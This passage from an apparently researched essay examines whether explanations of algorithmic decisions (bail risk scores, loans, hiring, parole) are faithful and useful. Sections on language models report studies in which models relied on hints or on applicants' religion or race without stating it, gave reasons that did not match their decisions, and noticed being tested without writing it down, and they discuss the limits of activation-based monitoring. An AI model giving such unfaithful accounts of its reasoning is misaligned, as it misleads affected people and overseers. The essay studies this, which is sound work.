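| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning nearly always contained a phrase about the professor, but by Claude's assessment, only about half the time did it include a statement that the answer relied on the professor. The same difference would matter to a defendant like Sam, who could read that "the file includes a statement from the arresting officer" without learning that the statement decided the outcome.

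People affected by a decision may also see less than these figures suggest. In a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a final answer may omit most of the reasoning simply because it is brief. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

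*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other language models. However, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models used a cue but wrote that they saw none. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. That is plausible if "faithful" means that the steps the model wrote influenced its answer, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know about the missing step.

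### Changing one fact about an applicant

An applicant's file contains many facts that ought not to matter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models from 2025 used such facts without citing them when deciding on job interviews, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested facts that might affect the decision, and the researchers' program wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one of them. The program then looked for facts that changed decisions more often in one direction than the other, but which the models cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

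One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, without citing religion in either response. It described the ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem in the refusal, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

A single pair of applications that differ only in religion proves little, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. But random changes should go in both directions equally often, and over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasons cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The gap in approvals shows that religion influenced the model's decisions in general, but not that it decided any particular applicant's case.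 Testing that would require repeated runs on both versions of the applicant's file.

Most of the effects on hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points, usually in favour of women or of applicants whose names suggested they were black. About a third of the effects the program detected across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. In many other cases the models cited the fact that had changed their decisions, so the program didn't count those cases.

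Bias can be larger in realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when models screened résumés with simple instructions not to discriminate. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. The models justified these decisions in neutral terms.

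Removing names doesn't prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks found that the name of a college was enough to produce a racial gap. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested anonymised résumés in Singapore and found that the models favoured candidates who appeared to be Chinese or Caucasian men. The languages a candidate spoke were enough to reveal ethnicity. Asking the models to explain their choices may have increased the bias, so an employer can't assume that requiring reasons makes the decisions more careful.

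If a stated reason is that an application lacks something, another test is to supply the missing item and ask the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small language models choosing between answers to quiz questions. In one of three runs, adding the supposedly missing fact moved the model's choice towards the rejected option more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The other two runs did not confirm this.

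About 32% of the specific objections were false, because the text already contained the fact that the model described as missing. If a hiring model made this mistake, a candidate could catch it without access to the model by comparing the reason with their résumé.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

Tests with hints depend on the model falling for them, and newer models do so less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured whether a written reason helps someone predict what the model will decide in similar cases. Their measure is

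gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 1 means the reason makes every prediction right, 0 means it is no help, and a negative gain means it misleads.

Suppose a language model makes the same decisions as the invented pre-trial model, and we want to predict its decisions for three people who each differ from Sam in one feature. It would flag the person with a pending charge, but not the person without a missed court date or the person aged 25 or over. Someone who knew only that the model had flagged Sam might guess that it would flag all three, and would be right about one. If they were also given the reason "Sam missed a court date", they would be right about two, a gain of (2/3 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.5. If the reason were "Sam missed a court date and is under 25", they would be right about all three, a gain of 1.

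Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from tables of real data on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other language models made the predictions. The reasons produced gains of 11 to 37%, which means that the best models' reasons corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

This is good evidence that the reasons contain information about the decisions, but much weaker evidence that the models can report how they made those decisions. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each reason with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Roughly nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from a plausible account of the answer that an unrelated model could also have written.

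Between 5 and 15% of the reasons led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on and wrote that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, though anyone who had believed its stated reason would have predicted that it would drive on again.

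In the income task, changes in education or occupation made a misleading reason more likely, but changes in protected characteristics (race, sex or age) did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they weighed relevant facts. But they measured average performance, and they warn that this may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious.

### Evidence from inside the model

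Researchers with access to a language model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic that translates activations into text. One copy of the model turns activations into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

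Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had represented its situation as a test without writing this down. It can also show that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so they need checking like any other post-hoc explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings with other methods.

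A hiring model can infer a candidate's race without using it in the decision. To test whether it used race, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether the decision changes. Karvonen and Marks found the pattern of activations that distinguished black from white candidates, and another for gender, and set both to a neutral midpoint. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The gap linked to college names also fell significantly, which is strong evidence that the models had been using those names as a sign of race, although no written reason had revealed it.

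This kind of evidence is becoming more important because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A court would have even less reason to treat such a translation as proof of why a model recommended detention. Only someone with access to the model's internals can produce one, which normally excludes the defendant and may exclude the court.

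### Reasons that would justify the decision anyway

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and a language model refuses an applicant whose debts are at 45%, writing that the debts are too high. The applicant can check both the figure and the rule. Even if something else influenced the model, the refusal is correct under the lender's rule.

Most decisions leave more room for judgment. In the example from Arcuschin and colleagues, each of Claude's two paragraphs would have seemed reasonable to someone who read only that one. But the debt ratio was the same in both applications, so it can't explain why the decisions differed. When the facts could support either outcome, a model, like a person, can argue well for one of them without showing why it chose that outcome. The argument can also hide a factor that the lender may not lawfully use, and it would fall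 short of the commentary on Regulation B, which requires the stated reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered.

A developer can avoid the problem by making the written reasoning produce the decision. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program and the computer runs it to get the answer. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can write as a program. For pre-trial decisions, a language model could read the file and fill in the nine entries of the Public Safety Assessment, and the published points tables would then determine the scores. The model might still misread the file, but the defendant could check each entry against the record.

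## Adequate for what: changing, contesting and justifying a decision

A defendant who can check every entry in a risk tool against the court record has a good chance of getting a wrong score corrected. The same check does nothing for someone who wants a better score next year, or for a court that is deciding whether to use the tool at all. Whether an explanation is adequate depends on what someone wants to do with it, and Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes:

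- Recourse means changing one's own circumstances so as to get a different decision in future.
- Contesting means challenging a past decision as wrong, so that the organisation reviews or reverses it.
- Justification means showing that the organisation may use the model at all, for everyone it scores.

People who seek recourse accept the decision and want to work with the model, while those who contest a decision suspect a mistake, which the organisation may prefer not to disclose. They also need different facts, since advice on recourse has to name something the person can change, while a complaint often concerns something they can't, such as race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that we can't expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes.

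### Changing the next decision

A counterfactual is enough for recourse if the person can make the change it describes, nothing else in their record changes, and the organisation still uses the same model when they apply again. "Repay £500 of your card balance and apply again this week" could meet all three conditions.

Sam's two counterfactuals are true but useless as advice, because Sam can't go back and attend the hearing, and can only wait to turn 25. Someone else under 25 with a clean record can get good advice from the same model, which is to attend their hearings.

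A change can also have side effects, which counterfactuals often leave out. Huang and Grote describe one remedy, which is to look for the easiest action instead of the smallest change in the record, using a causal model to predict everything the action would alter. This requires a lender to understand both its own model and its applicants' finances.

The lender's model may change too. Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan, learns that earning £45,000 would have been enough, and takes two years to reach it. If the lender has refitted its model by then and now requires £48,000, it will refuse the applicant again, although the explanation was true when the lender gave it. A lender could prevent this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

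Following advice may change a decision without achieving the purpose of recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, expect recourse to change the facts as well as the decision, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it. Suppose a model treats a low credit card balance as a good sign, and an applicant borrows from a brother to clear the card. The lender now approves the loan, but the applicant owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay. If many applicants do this, low balances will stop predicting repayment. The lender will refit the model, and the advice will stop working even for people who have really paid off their debts.

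### What it means for a decision to be wrong

To contest a decision, a person has to say what the right one would have been. Freiesleben and colleagues measure this by the organisation's own aims. Suppose a court wants to hold people who would otherwise miss their next hearing, accepts a threshold of 45%, and treats the invented model's score as the estimated chance of a missed hearing. There are then three decisions to compare:

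| Decision | Flag the person if | For Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | They would in fact miss the hearing | No flag if Sam would have come back |
| Epistemically correct | At least 45% of people with their true features would miss it | Flag if the real share is 50%, no flag if it is 40% |
| Actual | The model's estimate from the recorded features is at least 0.45 | Flag, because the estimate is 0.6 |

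A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the first of these standards, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the second. "Normative" here refers only to the court's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, such as the objection that 45% is far too low a risk to justify locking a person up.

Sam would most like to appeal to the first standard. But if the court holds Sam, nobody will find out whether Sam would have come back, so in practice Sam has to argue about the evidence.

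### Why an odd explanation is weak evidence

People often try to contest a decision by showing that its explanation makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from German credit data, in which a decision tree refused an applicant's request for 1,344 in credit but would have approved 1,382. Asking for slightly more should not turn a bad risk into a good one, so the tree seems to be wrong about at least one of the two requests. But the mistake could be approving the larger one, so the applicant has found a fault in the model without showing that the refusal was wrong.

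They prove that this is a general problem, even if the intuition behind the objection is sound. In an artificial example, each applicant has one feature, which equals their true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve anyone with a chance of at least 0.5, but its model gets the chances wrong:

| True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Epistemically correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
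| 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | approve | refuse |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | approve | refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | approve | approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |

Three kinds of explanation expose the fault, but none shows that the decision it explains is wrong:

- A counterfactual tells the applicant at 0.20 that the model would have approved someone at 0.26. Such similar people should get the same decision, but the wrong one is the approval at 0.26.
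- LIME, applied at 0.60, finds that a higher value of the feature lowers the estimate, when it should raise it. The estimates around 0.60 are wrong, but every decision between 0.50 and 0.70 is right.
- An anchor for the applicant at 0.55 states that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. That conflicts with the sound rule that nobody below 0.50 should get a loan, but the rule doesn't apply to this applicant.

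If a sound rule does cover the person, it can prove more than Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem about anchors suggests. Suppose nobody who has attended every hearing for ten years should be flagged, but the model flags such a person. The rule and the flag are enough to show that the flag is wrong, so an anchor would add nothing.

Sam is in the same position as the credit applicant. If Sam is a week short of 25, Sam's lawyer can object that the model would not flag a person two weeks older with the same record. The court could agree that the two deserve the same decision but start flagging the older person too.

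Leonelli makes a stronger objection to LIME and SHAP, which is that someone who challenges their explanations challenges only an approximation of the model. This objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which comes from running the model itself. The credit applicant's counterfactual is an exact fact about the tree, but it still doesn't settle which request the tree got wrong.

A complaint about discrimination is different because it need not be that the prediction was inaccurate. Huang and Grote argue that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough on its own to demand that an employer revoke a rejection. It doesn't matter whether more work experience would also have changed the result, or whether that would have been a smaller change. If the law barred courts from using age, "at 25 the model would not have flagged Sam" would also be a serious ground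 for complaint.

A person contesting a decision often needs more than a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case concerned employers' use of personality tests. Even if a better test result would have got him an interview, he still had to show that the disorder had affected the result and was not relevant to the job. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have such reports.

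Huang and Grote also ask for less than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They separate evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and they count a decision as contestable if the person can get a review. By that standard the credit applicant has plenty of evidence, because someone at the lender should look at a tree that treats larger requests more favorably, even if the refusal turns out to be right.

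### Wrong entries in the record

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The clearest is a wrong feature value. If Sam's missed court date was a clerical error, the correct score is 0.2, and the model would not have flagged Sam. To keep the flag, the court would have to argue that its model is wrong about people with clean records.

An error in the recorded values matters only if correcting it would change the decision. In this model, removing a wrongly recorded pending charge would never change it. The person therefore needs to see the recorded values and find out what the model would decide with the correct ones.

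An explanation is an unreliable way to find errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could more easily show her the whole record and ask her to check it, which would catch every error she can recognise.

Glenn Rodríguez had to find such an error without seeing how his score worked. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes his case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Over the next twenty-six years, he trained service dogs for wounded veterans, took college classes, and went a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the New York parole board denied him parole, citing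 his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" among its significant concerns.

COMPAS already took account of Rodríguez's official disciplinary record. Question 19 also asked the evaluator whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the evaluator had answered yes. The owner of COMPAS kept its formula secret, so Rodríguez could not tell whether this answer affected his score. He asked other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's evaluator had changed that answer from yes to no, and the man's score had fallen from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

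Rodríguez had in effect worked out a counterfactual by hand. It was strong evidence but not quite proof, because the score that fell from 8 to 1 was another man's. If COMPAS combines answers in the way the invented model combines the missed date with age, the same correction might have lowered Rodríguez's score by less. The company could have settled the question by running COMPAS once on his corrected form, without revealing the formula.

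In September the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer needed changing, but nobody produced a new score, even after Rodríguez filed a formal grievance. He went back to the parole board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time the board released him. We can't know whether a correct score would have freed him six months earlier. He had found the error and shown that it probably mattered, but he had no way to make anyone run the program again.

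The answer to Question 19 was also an opinion, which is harder to prove wrong than a date. A court clerk can check whether Sam attended a hearing, but the answer to whether somebody "appears" to have notable disciplinary issues depends on the evaluator. Rodríguez saw that evaluators had answered "no" for some men with recent violence on their records.

### Disagreement between equally good models

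Another kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models decide the same case differently. Developers make many choices that the data don't determine, such as which random numbers start the fitting process, and these choices can change the decision about Sam without changing the model's accuracy on test cases.

Suppose the developer refits the court's model 100 times, changing only such choices, and 70 of the models flag Sam while 30 don't. If flagging Sam is epistemically correct, 30% of the models are wrong, and otherwise 70% are. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about Sam. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the smaller share is always a lower limit on this chance, provided that the recorded features are right. They recommend telling people this figure, and drawing the models at random without looking at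 the person's record, so that nobody can pick the ones that agree.

This disagreement is weaker evidence than a wrong entry. The 30% describes the process that produced the model, not the chance that Sam's flag is wrong, because the 30 dissenting models could be the mistaken ones. I think a 70 to 30 split is a good reason for a judge to look at the case again, but hardly enough to reverse the flag automatically. A court might reasonably go further if it refuses to let an arbitrary technical choice decide whether someone is held. Even agreement among all 100 models wouldn't prove much, since they could have learned the same mistake from the same data.

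If the two invented models that gave Sam identical SHAP values were equally accurate, this argument would not help Sam, because both models flag Sam. It would help a person under 25 with a clean record and no pending charge, because only the second model flags that person.

### Evidence the model never received

Finally, a person may have relevant information that the model has no feature for. Suppose Sam missed the hearing because of an emergency operation and has a letter from the hospital. The record is accurate, the score is still 0.6, and every equally good model might give the same result. But people who missed a hearing because of surgery may be much more likely to come back than others who missed one. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence, and appeal to the philosophical principle that a belief should rest on all the available evidence.

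They also offer a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions are ideal. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5, but with a different threshold, such as the court's 0.45, that number can go up. The result still holds if wrongful flags and missed ones are weighted as the threshold implies. However, real judges don't make ideal predictions, and they may give a letter too much or too little weight.

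An explanation can help someone contest a prediction by showing which argument they have to answer. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whose hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that the prediction depends on his vegan diet. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and his body tends to have too much iron. He can accept that the model is right about most vegans and still argue that its pattern doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows a good deal about iron.

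The court can't calculate how much the hospital letter should lower Sam's score, because the model wasn't trained on such letters, so a person has to read it and decide. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, and recommend that organisations let people submit evidence the model didn't use, especially when the model is not very accurate.

### Letting people question the model

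One way to give people the facts they need is to let them test altered versions of their own case. Huang and Grote propose allowing each person a limited number of these tests. The person chooses the changes, so the organisation can't select only the counterfactuals that suit it. Sam and Rodríguez would each have needed only one test.

Huang and Grote limit the number of answers because someone with enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. The limit makes some complaints hard to investigate. A hiring model might still reject an applicant if only her race or only her sex is changed, but accept her if both are. There are seven combinations to test with three suspect characteristics and 63 with six, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

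People may also not know what to ask. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder, but might not have realised it could affect a personality test for a job. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the model and the relevant law and can help people choose their questions, as a doctor asks about habits that a patient would not think to mention. They accept that this would cost money, and that knowing how a model works helps some people to game it, especially those who are already well off.

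For a court, I would also require that the answers come from the same version of the model that made the decision, and that someone have a duty to act on them. Otherwise a defendant could have good evidence and still not get the score changed, as happened to Rodríguez.

### Justifying the use of a model

None of this shows whether a court should use the model. That depends on how often its predictions are correct, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it predicts the right thing. Huang and Grote give the example of health costs, which may not be a good measure of how much care people need. A model could predict costs perfectly and still lead to help going to the wrong patients.

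Ordinary people can't be expected to test these things, so Huang and Grote hold developers and the organisations that use the models responsible. Experts have to test the model and publish the results in a form that others can check. The trial of Durham's HART provided this kind of evidence. It found that HART was barely more accurate than custody officers, which no explanation of a single forecast could have revealed.

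A good overall record does not settle an individual complaint. A model that is right 95% of the time may be wrong about Yaojun, and a model that treats two groups equally on average may still have rejected one person because of race. Explanations of individual decisions can raise questions about the whole model, for instance if a feature that it should not use keeps appearing in them, but somebody has to examine many decisions to answer those questions.

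### Simplified explanations as idealisations

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends methods like LIME against Rudin's objection that a simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere. He replies that the objection would also count against a good deal of physics. He accepts that LIME's formula works differently from the model it explains and that the two sometimes disagree, but he argues that LIME can still give people a significant degree of understanding.

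Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It falsely assumes that the molecules have no effect on one another. A more accurate equation includes those effects but is harder to use, and under many conditions it gives nearly the same answer. Scientists call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. He argues that an idealisation can make a model simple enough to grasp, show that what it leaves out makes little difference, and direct attention to the causes that matter for the question.

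LIME's formula can do the same for a complex classifier. It treats the classifier as a weighted sum, which it isn't, but may still correctly show that a high ratio of debt to income was important to a refusal. Being simpler than the model is therefore not enough reason to reject an explanation, though a particular explanation may still leave out something important.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, takes up that question with a less successful idealisation. In 2021 a model from the Dutch health institute treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only 5 kilometres, and nitrogen from farms as if it spread much further. This saved computing time but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the limit. The gas law is acceptable despite being false about molecules because the falsehood barely affects the pressure, whereas the Dutch model misstated how much pollution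 came from each source, which was what people wanted to know.

Sullivan applies an account of idealisation on which an explanation may distort or omit only what makes no difference to the result. She suggests testing this by removing any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking that the decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that had applied this test to explanation methods, though deletion tests that keep only the top-ranked features come close. She judges that LIME and SHAP don't reliably meet the standard. Counterfactuals come straight from the model, but she points out that choosing one also involves a judgment about what is relevant.

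Sam's summary, "missed a court date and is under 25", adequately explains the flag because it leaves out only the pending charge, which can't change the flag. It wouldn't adequately explain the score, because a pending charge adds 0.2.

But a lawyer who wants to correct the record needs an explanation that not only passes the test but is also right about what would happen without each fact it names. The second invented model also flags Sam with or without a charge, so the same summary passes the test, but that model would still flag Sam if the clerk removed the missed date. LIME's formula was wrong in this way for the defendant who is like Sam but has a pending charge.

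The reader also has to know what has been simplified. A physicist knows that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, and that the forces between molecules were left out on purpose. Sam can't tell whether the summary omits the pending charge because it made no difference or because the form had room for only two reasons. Sullivan therefore asks for tests of whether people understand an explanation's purpose and limits.

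For the invented model, two more sentences would fix the summary: "If either of these facts had been false, the model would not have flagged Sam. A pending charge would have made no difference to the flag." The first sentence would be false of the second model, so unlike the original summary, it gives Sam's lawyer a reason to check whether Sam really missed that hearing.

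## What explanations do to the people who read them

Even if a summary gives Sam's lawyer a good reason to check the court record, the lawyer may not check it. In experiments on how people respond to explanations, researchers measure four outcomes. An explanation may help people predict what a model will do, notice when it is wrong, or make better decisions with its help. It may also make them more willing to accept the model's decisions, whether or not they should.

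### Understanding a model but missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, 1,250 of them in the first. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. Some got a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others got one with eight. About half of each group saw the formula, and the rest saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed. Another group estimated prices without a model.

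People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst. But those who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. They would have done better to follow the model, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

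The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than people who had one.

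The participants were members of the public estimating prices, and a judge may read a points table more carefully. But the results are a reason not to assume that a judge who can see how a tool works will notice when it gives an absurd score.

### Agreeing more without deciding better

Several early experiments found that explanations improved decisions overall. In most of them, however, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time without help and 75% with it, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

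In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer.

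On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on this task (88%) or on the other two.

That overall result combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the exam questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 84% of the reviews, a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel out a loss of about five points on the rest. A court that measured only overall accuracy could miss a large increase in the number of AI mistakes its judges failed to catch.

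People also felt more helped than they were. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw highlights chosen by a person rather than a program rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The participants who saw the highlights were not significantly more accurate.

Later experiments gave inconsistent results, as Haag noted in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024). *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found that people did better with an AI that explained its answers than with no AI. But adding explanations to an AI's answers improved performance only slightly. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average benefit may be an overestimate.

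### Parole decisions and real judges

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of parole recommendations on 48 Americans without special expertise. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates based on COMPAS records under three conditions, in an order that varied between participants: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The recommendations were right only half the time, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers rather than a real model.

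Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, because each participant's accuracy differed less between black and white candidates, and between men and women. But each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and accuracy gaps tend to be larger by chance when there are fewer decisions.

| | Alone | AI recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
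|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The last row is the average gap for someone who has a 60% chance of being right about every candidate, regardless of race or sex. This gap falls about as much as the real gaps do. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could explain the whole improvement.

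They also found that 63% of parole denials were correct with the charts, compared with 45% for people working alone. The 45% is hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so someone who is right 60% of the time should be right in more than half of their denials.

Real judges may respond differently. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes two field studies of judges who received risk scores. In Virginia, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, giving judges the scores had little overall effect on their decisions. Explaining a score is unlikely to change much if the judge hardly uses it, though neither result concerns explanations.

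Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what a judge knows. According to *Man and machine* (2026), participants receive only information that is relevant to risk and consistent from case to case. They have little reason to overrule the AI except a feeling that its answer looks wrong, while a judge may have evidence that the model never received, such as a hospital letter explaining a missed court date.

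### Trusting a model because of what its explanation leaves out

Explanations can also affect a court's decision about whether to use a model at all. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, recruited 47 law students who had at least some familiarity with bail. They first asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous jail time and previously missed court dates.

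The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender but ignored the two facts the students most wanted. They also wrote three simplified sets of rules to explain it, each of which agreed with the model on more than 97% of test cases. This was possible because other features in the data were correlated with race and gender. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

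| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The researchers had warned every student that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' written comments confirmed that they had mostly looked for race and gender.

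Readable rules helped here, unlike in the apartment experiments. Anyone who reads a list of rules can see that it includes race. But a person has to compare the formula with an apartment's details to notice that the price is wrong because the apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. So publishing a model may do more to stop a court from adopting an unacceptable one than to help a judge catch a bad score.

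Explainability and trust are weakly correlated across many kinds of AI system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196. They call this moderate, but it means explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation also does not show that people trusted the systems that deserved it. Atf and Lewis recommend aiming for trustworthy systems rather than for trust itself.

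### When acceptance helps and when it harms

In November 2026, University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin announced a study in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI (ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*). One group learned how the AI worked in general, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

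Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The announcement gives no standard deviations, so readers can't compare these differences with the ordinary variation between people. The ruling was also imaginary, and people may act differently when it is real and an appeal costs money.

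The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the effect on trust to a feeling of being treated with respect. That feeling is a benefit in itself if the court really does treat people with respect. Accepting a correct ruling also spares the person the cost and worry of a hopeless appeal and leaves the court more time for other cases. But when a ruling is wrong, an explanation that discourages an appeal does harm, because an appeal may be the only way to correct the ruling.

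Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, 100 of them wrong, and an explanation lowers the share of people who appeal from 50% to 40%, whether or not the decision was right. The court receives 90 fewer appeals against correct decisions, but also 10 fewer against wrong ones. A good explanation would lead fewer people to appeal correct decisions and more people to appeal wrong ones.

To do that, an explanation has to contain something that differs between right and wrong decisions. If Sam's missed court date is a clerical error, Sam can learn what to dispute from "you missed a court date and are under 25." A general description of the tool would be the same whether or not the record was correct. In the Dublin study, the general explanation lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation did (0.93 points). Most of the fall therefore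 didn't depend on people learning anything about their own case. A future experiment could test the harm directly by giving some participants a ruling based on a fact they know to be false.

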